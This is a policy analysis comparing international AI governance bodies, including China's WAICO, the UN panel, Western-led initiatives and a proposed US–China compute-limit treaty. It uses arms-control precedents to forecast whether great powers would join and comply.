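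China's conduct in the Nuclear Suppliers Group also looks like bargaining. In November 2024, the foreign ministry defended every country's right to help make export control rules, and on the same page it said that China had prompted "serious discussions" about who may participate in the group. China has used those discussions to keep India out. The ministry says it prefers universal agreements, and it could reply that a right to help write those does not include a right to join an existing group, but China has kept its own membership in this one.

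China did not always want the seats it could have had. At a dinner in June 1972, Cohen suggested to Zhou Enlai and his advisers that China nominate a judge for the International Court of Justice. The Chinese officials laughed. They expected most of the judges to be prejudiced against an Asian communist state, and China had long distrusted rulings by outsiders. It also had so few qualified people that in 1973 its ambassador to the UN, Huang Hua, had to ask his wife, an economist by training, to fill China's place on the General Assembly's legal committee.

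### India, Russia and the United States

India makes the same complaint about the Budapest Convention, though it has less obvious reason to use the complaint as a pretext. Zhang and Creemers note that India had aligned its laws with the convention in the 2000s and would gain more than any other state from its technical assistance. Yet not having negotiated the text remains one of India's main reasons for staying out. Because China and India are rivals, it is hard to dismiss the argument as a Chinese invention. But India also rejected the NPT and the test ban treaty after helping to negotiate both, so participation was not enough to secure its support either.

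Russia could not make the same argument about the Budapest Convention because it had helped write the treaty, so it objected to Article 32(b) instead. The United States has complained about procedure when others controlled it. In May 2021, it saw a "surprise text" in the resolution on the UN cybercrime talks as an attempt to avoid dialogue, according to EU Cyber Direct, a European research project. The United States said it wanted a "balanced, inclusive, consensus-based process", wording similar to that of Chinese white papers.

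### From the 2023 AI initiative to WAICO

Chinese officials have already made this argument about AI, though most of the rules do not yet exist. President Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It called for a greater voice for developing countries and for UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed exclusive groups and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The day before the announcement, the United States had tightened limits on advanced chip exports to China, so the initiative combined a call for broader participation with a practical grievance.

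Chinese officials have since shifted their emphasis from having a voice in others' rules to creating an organisation of China's own. Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025 that WAICO could offer cooperation on "governance rules and technological standards", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he presented its creation as an answer to the Global South. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) quotes him on preventing a "new historical injustice in AI".

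How much China will pay for this role is less clear. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the June white paper as balancing global ambitions with financial restraint.

The foreign ministry's July 2026 position paper also calls for global standards for testing large AI models and assessing their risks. If WAICO writes such standards, China will not be able to object that others made them without it, and will have to base any refusal to follow them on what they require.

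## Who are the founding members of today's AI institutions?

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025, and the founding agreement was ready for signature there a year later. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Putin, signed for Russia, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

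China has applied the title of founding member broadly. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed the agreement at the end of July. On 9 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the Shanghai business outlet Yicai (2026) put the number of founding members at 38. China was the first state to ratify, and its legislature had approved the agreement only three days earlier, according to the text of the decision in Beijing Daily (2026), so the spokesman was counting states that had only signed. The AIIB and the IAEA counted a state as a founder only if it had also ratified.

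The first 37 signatories of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are mostly developing countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists sixteen in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, counts Russia and five of its neighbours among the original twenty-nine. The signatories do not include the United States, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. India's four fellow original members of the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa) all signed.

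SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population. The true figure is closer to two-fifths, and China accounts for more than 40 percent of those people.

### The WAICO agreement

The law professor Magliveras (2026) analysed the agreement article by article. Any state may apply to join, and a Council of the members approves applications. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. A member can leave on one year's written notice.

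Magliveras mentions no extra votes, reserved seats or other privileges for founders. If there are none, founding membership is worth even less than at the AIIB. Magliveras also does not discuss how members can amend the agreement. This matters to founders because an easy procedure would let later members rewrite the terms that founders had accepted.

China has no veto under these voting rules. Suppose that all 38 founders ratify and all of them vote. A decision would need 26 votes, so thirteen members could block it, and China would have to find twelve allies. If only the minimum of 26 members attended, eighteen votes would be enough to pass a decision and nine to block it. (Magliveras's own figures are slightly too low. For an organisation of twenty-nine, Magliveras says that thirteen votes could carry a decision, but two-thirds of the necessary twenty members is fourteen, unless some abstain.)

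China accepted a good deal less formal control in WAICO than it has in the AIIB, where it can block major decisions alone. It will probably have more influence in WAICO than its one vote gives it, since it hosts the headquarters and many members want its technology. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape the rules together or adopt Chinese standards.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so China needed only two partners to start it. Magliveras worries that a tiny organisation could then act in the name of a large one. With three members, two could hold a meeting, and one of those two could pass a decision if the other abstained.

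WAICO's functions are to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, encourage open-source software, and align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. It deals only with civilian AI. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could later produce legally binding rules without a new treaty. That is possible, but none of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspecting laboratories or limiting what developers may build. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the Shanghai conference where Xi presented WAICO, describes it as "an infrastructure-and-capacity initiative". An analyst at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, also suspects that people are wrong to see it mainly as a norm-setting body. For now,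 China can comply by hosting meetings, paying its dues and exporting technology, all of which it wants to do anyway.

### Fifteen AI institutions compared

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a 2026 paper by Guey, Bougault and colleagues, compares WAICO with fourteen other international AI institutions and agreements. They finished their draft in June, before the signing, and relied on China's statements about its plans. Four of the five researchers are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

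They scored how much each text emphasises certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act scored −2, at the other end of the scale. The researchers also recorded who may join. They found no existing organisation that was open to every state, free of any test of political values, and centred on development. Only China's 2023 AI initiative had all three features, and it was a declaration rather than an organisation.

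One weakness of the index is that it treats rights and safety as the opposite of development. A body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, the same as one that gave weight only to sovereignty. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they scored WAICO from a founding statement but several other bodies from negotiated law, and that they did not formally test whether other coders would assign the same scores.

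They did make three predictions that others could check:

- WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries.
- It would set no political condition for joining.
- Few of its members would belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western body.

All three predictions have held so far. Of the first 37 signatories, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Partnership. But the predictions were fairly safe, since the press had already reported which regions China was inviting. The Council could also apply an unwritten political test, since it has the power to approve applications.

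Guey and colleagues gave WAICO 1 out of 5 for formal organisation, which they measured by a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. That score is already out of date because the July agreement provides for all five, although the secretariat and budget still have to be set up.

### Western-led bodies

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to support research and practical projects. The United States, Britain, Japan and India were founders, while China and Russia were not. Members had to share a commitment to human rights and democratic values, a requirement that Guey and colleagues call a "values gate". In 2024 the Partnership merged its work with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The Partnership gives advice that does not bind its members.

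A state can take part in both groups, as Serbia has. It hosted the Partnership's summit in Belgrade in December 2024 and signed the WAICO agreement nineteen months later. CEIAS warned that Serbia was lending "early legitimacy" to a Chinese alternative to rights-based AI governance, but Serbia may simply have wanted access to both groups.

The network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, has a narrower job. Nine countries and the EU founded it in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as host. The founders included Kenya, now a WAICO signatory, but not China, India or Russia. The institutes have tested models jointly and compared their methods, but the network cannot make a company hand over a model.

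Chinese researchers and institutions responded with a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in public in early 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment for Chinese governance of advanced AI. The association gives foreign institutes an organization to talk to in China but does not make China a member of their network.

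The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is the only Western-led AI agreement written as a treaty. Parties must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, so it would barely affect the development of new models. The United States helped negotiate the text and signed it in September 2024. By August 2026, according to Magliveras, no state had ratified it. China, India and Russia did not help draft it.

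### Bletchley and Paris

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed on a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States, China and India were among the signatories, but Russia was not.

The Bletchley declaration committed its signatories only to more discussion and research. Britain excluded China from talks on the second day, where companies and like-minded governments discussed testing new models. Chinese officials attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. China's status as a founder at Bletchley was not enough to secure its signature in Seoul, though its exclusion from the testing talks may have reduced its interest.

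The positions were reversed in February 2025, when China, India and France were among about sixty signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States declined to sign, as did Britain, which had founded this series of summits fifteen months earlier. Vice President Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

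Neither signing the declaration at Bletchley nor refusing to sign the statement in Paris had consequences for the United States, because both texts are non-binding. A new American government had also taken office between the two summits.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN offers every state a seat. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and then a Chinese one on building AI capacity in poorer countries. The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

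The panel has forty experts, who serve as individuals. They review the evidence but do not prescribe policy. In its preliminary report (2026), the panel promises an assessment free of undue optimism or pessimism. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Magliveras notes that neither body can produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

The United States opposed even the UN's AI panel. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

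American officials still took part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. WAICO's agreement commits it to working towards convergence with the UN process, but Asia Society describes it as running alongside that process instead of within it.

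### Where the great powers stand

China supports both the UN bodies and its own organisation. The United States helped found most of the Western-led bodies but has moved away from multilateral AI governance since 2025. Russia is absent from the Western-led bodies but has joined China's organisation. Digital Watch's *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026) describes closer ties between the two countries on AI after Putin visited Beijing in May.

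India is harder to classify. It helped found the Global Partnership on AI, signed the Bletchley Declaration and co-chaired the Paris summit, but it was not among WAICO's first 37 signatories. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer in the Indian foreign affairs magazine *India's World*, calls China an "aspiring architect" of the global order for AI. Rivalry with China is an obvious reason for India to stay out, but India still joined the AIIB, where it can borrow a great deal of money.

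The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly. In Geneva in May 2024, their officials met for the first time to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, under President Trump, the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. Asia Society thinks proposals to stop people from using AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks have better prospects in China than proposals based on fears of losing control of AI.

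An incident channel is useful only if both sides answer. China and the United States agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone link between their defence ministries, but China's defence minister declined an American call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Answering a call during a similar crisis over AI would be much better evidence of commitment than setting up a channel.

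### Powers to inspect and restrict

None of these international bodies can inspect an AI laboratory or stop a company from training a model. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, fine their developers and restrict the sale of a model in Europe. American and Chinese companies must obey it if they want European customers, although neither country's government helped write it. But the Commission cannot enforce it against a model that a company develops and uses only outside Europe.

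| Body or text | Founders or first signatories | Absent powers | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI (2020) | United States, Britain, Japan, India, EU and ten others | China, Russia | None |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and India | Russia | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Council members, with the United States, Japan and Canada in the talks | China, India, Russia | Protect human rights when using AI, once in force |
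| EU AI Act (2024) | EU members | All powers outside the EU | Companies must meet safety and transparency rules to sell in Europe |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | United States, Britain, Japan, EU and six others | China, India, Russia | None |
| Paris statement (2025) | About sixty signatories, including China, India and France | United States, Britain, Russia | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | UN General Assembly | None, but the United States voted against the panel's members | None |
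| WAICO (2026) | China, Russia, Brazil and 34 others by the end of July | United States, India, Japan, EU members | Pay annual contributions, once in force |

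## What does the record predict for an international AI oversight body?

An oversight body for AI would need the power to limit how states and companies develop AI and the power to check that they comply. No international institution has either power today. How a great power treats such a body will depend on who founds it and what it requires of its members.

### Shared tests and training limits

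Part of the body's work would be to coordinate its members, who could agree on common tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and warn each other about serious incidents. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid gains in AI capability. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also proposes a shared way to define urgent safety concerns and an exchange of research.

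Common AI tests resemble technical standards. A company that sells in many countries would rather pass one test than ten, so great powers will probably adopt common tests whoever writes them, as Chinese operators adopted GSM. Compliance with incident reporting is less certain, because a government that reports a failure exposes its own weakness and mostly helps others. China once waited until three years of rocket launches had passed before registering them with the UN, and its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in 2023. Founding members and later joiners will probably both report late and selectively.

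Limiting AI training and inspecting data centres are restraint tasks. A government is less tempted to cheat the more dangerous it thinks the technology is. In the earlier example, two rivals get 3 each from mutual restraint, while a lone cheat gets 4. If a secret AI project also has a probability p of causing a disaster worth −10 to everyone, the cheat's expected payoff is 4(1 − p) − 10p, or 4 − 14p, which is less than 3 once p exceeds about 7 percent. A government therefore has reason to cheat on a rival that holds back if it puts the risk at 2 percent, but not if it puts the risk at 10 percent.

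However, fear of disaster is not enough to make a state hold back if its rival is going to build the system anyway. Holding back would leave most of the risk in place and give the rival whatever benefit there is. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) therefore proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The pact would not require trust, but each side would need enough confidence that the other was also holding back.

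### A draft treaty with two founders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the risk of AI causing human extinction, published the most detailed proposal for restraint in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al. 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 percent risk of extinction as unacceptable, and they call the incentive to cheat illusory because everyone would lose a race to build superintelligence.

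The treaty would limit the amount of computing that goes into training a model, measured in single arithmetic operations.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024, so both countries would have to stop work they were already doing. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a single hidden cluster below that size would be of little use to anyone trying to cheat.

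An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, pay for the organisation and appoint the head of a technical body, whose decisions either member could veto. Only the Council could amend the treaty, but other states could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. A member could leave on a year's notice, but only after surrendering or disabling its large clusters. As a last resort, members could use force against anyone who tried to build superintelligence, including a state that had left.

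The founders' veto creates a serious weakness. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Their version also lets the inspected state reject individual inspectors.

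Other provisions partly make up for this. Both founders would run their own verification, using satellites and other intelligence, and would receive everything the technical body collected. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These sources might reveal a secret data centre, but if the founder that owned it could veto a visit, the other founder might have to choose between doing nothing and attacking the data centre.

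Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the treaty today. They sketch a gradual route that starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, moves to yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and ends with binding limits.

### Estimating the odds

Neither the US nor the Chinese government currently wants to slow AI development. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to do so as "fearmongering" and that President Trump had indicated he was not interested. Leicht and Singer think Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

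The estimates below therefore assume that negotiators have already agreed on a text that limits training and allows inspections. The last two columns also assume that the rules have taken effect and, in the American-led case, that China has joined. "Gives up a project" means that within five years a great-power member stops or shrinks a training programme it had announced or begun, because the rules require it.

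| Founders | China signs | United States signs | A great power gives up a project | Great-power members stay ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China together | 85% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| American-led group, China joins late | 40% | 85% | 55% | 60% |
| China, without the United States | 95% | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| All states, through the UN | 80% | 35% | 25% | 70% |

These percentages are judgements from a handful of cases, and the evidence would not rule out moving most of them by 20 points.

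### The United States and China together

The closest precedents are the treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated with each other. Two governments that have bargained over every line of a treaty will usually sign it. American ratification is much less certain, since the Senate rejected both membership in the League of Nations and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. A president could avoid the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty by using an agreement that needs only a majority in both houses of Congress, as Nixon did in 1972 with the SALT freeze on missile launchers.

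The ABM Treaty gives some reason to expect governments to comply even when they have to give something up. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Founders also cheated on the Washington Naval Treaty, often on ship sizes that rivals could not easily measure. A training run is much harder to see from space than a radar, so the estimate of 60 percent depends on having inspectors inside data centres. Without them, 30 percent would be more reasonable. The prediction is wrong if neither government has stopped or shrunk a programme within five years.

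The United States left both the ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles after about thirty years. It left the second in 2019, citing Russian violations. The estimated chance that both founders stay in an AI oversight body for ten years is only 60 percent, because AI changes faster than missiles did and either power could come to think it was about to win. An exit by either founder within the decade would count against this estimate.

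### An American-led group that China joins late

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has proposed something close to this. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each leading company.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

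Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is mainly about legislation. It proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a managed pace of development, and speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors. It does not propose an international body, and only restates the earlier plan for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

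The plan has a practical advantage, since a few allied governments could start without waiting for Beijing. But it asks China to accept limits while the United States keeps restricting its supply of chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written with Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. (Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because export controls hold back its Chinese competitors.)

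The NPT supports Salib's argument, since its cut-off date favoured China, which eventually joined, and disadvantaged India, which never did. An AI agreement that froze an American lead would put China in India's position. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would partly avoid this problem by setting the same low limit for everyone, though they admit that it would give up the American lead.

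Salib and Goldstein's remedy is for the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions. American pressure made China cancel nuclear projects in Iran, which were few and visible, but it worked less well on missile parts. China can also retaliate more effectively now, as its restrictions on rare earth exports showed in 2025.

China joined the NPT twenty-four years after it opened for signature and negotiated for fifteen years to enter the World Trade Organization. The Missile Technology Control Regime rejected its application. The estimated chance that China would join an AI oversight body within ten years is therefore 40 percent even if the founders offered it a permanent seat on the governing council, and about 15 percent if they did not. If China joined within ten years on the founders' existing terms, this prediction would be badly wrong.

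Once China had joined, its compliance should depend mostly on the limits and the inspections. The small gap between 55 and 60 percent reflects the possibility that terms written by others would suit China less well. Evidence that China was breaking inspected limits while the founders kept them would suggest a much larger gap.

### A Chinese-led body without the United States

This forecast is the most certain of the four, and its main precedent is the AIIB. China would almost certainly sign and stay in an agreement it had initiated, but it would have little reason to restrict its own developers while American companies continued to develop AI. WAICO has no power to impose such restrictions. Even if it gained that power later, its rules on training would probably stay close to what China already intended to do.

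If China cancelled a large training run because the body required it, or let foreign inspectors into a military data centre, the 10 percent forecast for compliance that requires a major sacrifice would look far too low. China's continued membership would be very weak evidence of such compliance. The United States has stayed out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank for more than ten years, so the 5 percent chance that it would sign on to the AI body may be too high.

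### A UN negotiation

China says it prefers the UN, and a detailed plan for a UN body exists. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) came from a group co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. It calls for UN treaties with binding compliance mechanisms, public reviews of how well states keep their commitments, and hearings on how the body reaches major decisions. To discourage withdrawals, it would tie each country's international reputation to regular assessments of its participation.

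China looks much more likely than the United States to sign an agreement creating an AI oversight body. The test ban suggests that reputation can matter to China, whose diplomats wanted to avoid condemnation. But concern for its reputation has not kept the United States in UNESCO or the Paris Agreement, and Washington has already rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies.

A UN text might also never take effect. The test ban treaty and the UN cybercrime convention still lack the ratifications they need. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more hopeful precedent, because the United States and China both ratified it in April 1997, about four years after signing. But chemical weapons were of little use to states with nuclear ones, while both governments expect a great deal from AI. If, within five years of signing, both ratified an AI treaty with inspections, the test ban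 would have been the wrong precedent.

### Substitutes for being there at the start

If China or the United States is absent when others write the rules, the founders can still make it easier for that state to join later, most simply by reserving a seat for it. The IAEA's method of choosing its board gave China a seat in the year it joined. The United States has been offered a seat on the seabed mining authority's council but still has not joined the Law of the Sea convention. A seat may remove a reason for staying out, but it can't make up for rules that the state dislikes.

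Scheduled revision gives late joiners a say in future rules and keeps training limits up to date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for the three years between review conferences, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²², less than a twentieth of the limit. Their treaty would restrict research to slow this trend, and in an emergency the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately for thirty days.

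Regular conferences help a newcomer only if it can vote on the changes. India was able to influence 5G at a late stage because 3GPP kept publishing new releases and let India's standards body take part in them. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, a newcomer outside the Council could attend every conference and still have no vote on amendments.

The technical annexes give a late joiner another way to shape the rules. Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail, including the exact definition of an AI chip, to annexes that negotiators would write later. Every member would also send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict. In the missile regime, China accepted the guidelines but not the list of controlled parts, and then helped Iran in ways it could call consistent with its promise. If Chinese experts had helped write the list, China would have had less room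 to claim that it did not apply. The experts would need influence at home, though. China's space engineers helped negotiate debris rules but could not stop the 2007 anti-satellite test.

Verification that each side runs itself is the most promising substitute for the restraint tasks. Let g be what a state gains by cheating, L the total loss it would suffer from punishment, and q the chance that others catch it. Cheating does not pay as long as

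g ≤ qL.

If a state gains 2 from cheating (g) and loses 5 if caught (L), the chance of catching it (q) must be at least 40 percent to deter it. Better verification raises q for founders and late joiners alike. It also lets each government collect its own evidence, which it is more likely to believe.

amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests a Cold War precedent as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States doubted that it could check Soviet compliance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. Both had helped write the treaty in 1974, but that had not been enough to bring it into force.

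AI has no equivalent of seismic monitoring yet. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run can look much like any other use of a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several proposals, including an international agency like the IAEA, a treaty on secure chips modelled on the NPT, and a global "pause button" for computing. It finds that they all depend on tools that are not ready for this use, such as chips that record how much computing they do and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Even good tools would need checking, because neither power would trust a device that the other had built alone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes mutual verification of hardware and code among its options.

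### Do founding seats weaken or delay the rules?

A great power can use its place in the negotiations to weaken verification. In the test ban talks, China pressed for a high threshold for approving inspections, and the veto in the 2025 draft would have a similar effect. Defenders of such concessions usually argue that a weaker rule that binds the two leading AI powers achieves more than a strict one that either of them ignores. That argument holds for the level of the limits, since a limit that is somewhat too high still stops the largest training runs. It is much less convincing for inspections, because even a low limit may do nothing to restrain a state that can block every visit to its own secret sites.

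Founders could answer this objection by negotiating over the limits but not over the inspected state's vote. For example, they could keep the Council's veto over new rules but copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedure. China and the United States have both been subject to that procedure since 1997, although it remains largely untested.

Including a reluctant power can also delay an agreement. The test ban talks lasted about two years and seven months, and China kept testing throughout. If AI methods kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given capability would fall about seventeenfold during talks of that length. A limit could therefore be out of date before anyone signed the agreement.

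Founding the body without a great power would not necessarily bring limits sooner, because that power's developers would not be bound until it joined, and China has often taken more than a decade to join such regimes. It would be better to agree on a temporary limit when the talks open. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did this in 1958, when they paused nuclear testing while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed testing, so a temporary limit would give negotiators time, but a treaty would still be needed.

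### States outside the core

A body that the United States and China founded could also entrench their power over other countries. Under the 2025 draft, the two would decide who else joined the Council, which inspections went ahead and how the treaty changed. Other members would have to declare their chips and accept American and Chinese inspectors, and would have no vote on any of this.

Many states already have little part in making AI rules. According to a UN count cited by the World Internet Conference, only seven of the UN's 193 members took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives, and 118 took part in none. The Conference's criticism of "small cliques" would apply to a Council of two as well as to Western groups. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that the United States, the European Union and large companies shape rules that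 poorer countries then have to follow, although those countries often have other priorities. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, for example, lists electronic waste, pressure on water supplies and the loss of indigenous knowledge among the risks of AI, and a limit on training would do little about these three.

Scher and colleagues reply that a small Council can act quickly and could expand to include other states with power over AI. They also expect most states to join to gain security and access to permitted AI. That seems plausible for the many countries that could not afford a training run near the limit, because they would give up little by signing. But the promise of expansion is weak, since either founder could veto a new Council member.

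India is the state most likely to refuse to join. It helped negotiate both the NPT and the test ban but rejected them, partly because they preserved the established nuclear powers' advantage. It would probably not accept binding limits on its AI industry from a Council on which China had a veto and India had no seat. If India joined within five years, its nuclear record would be a poor guide to its conduct on AI.

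Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Beijing would not let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States. Taiwan has accepted those inspections without being a party to the NPT or having a vote in the agency. But it depends heavily on American protection, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what India or Brazil would accept.

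Some of these states could have a real part in enforcing the limits without controlling them. For instance, the treaty could let any ten members order an inspection even if the inspected state objects. That would make secret projects in both founding countries riskier, but it would also give Washington and Beijing a new reason not to sign.
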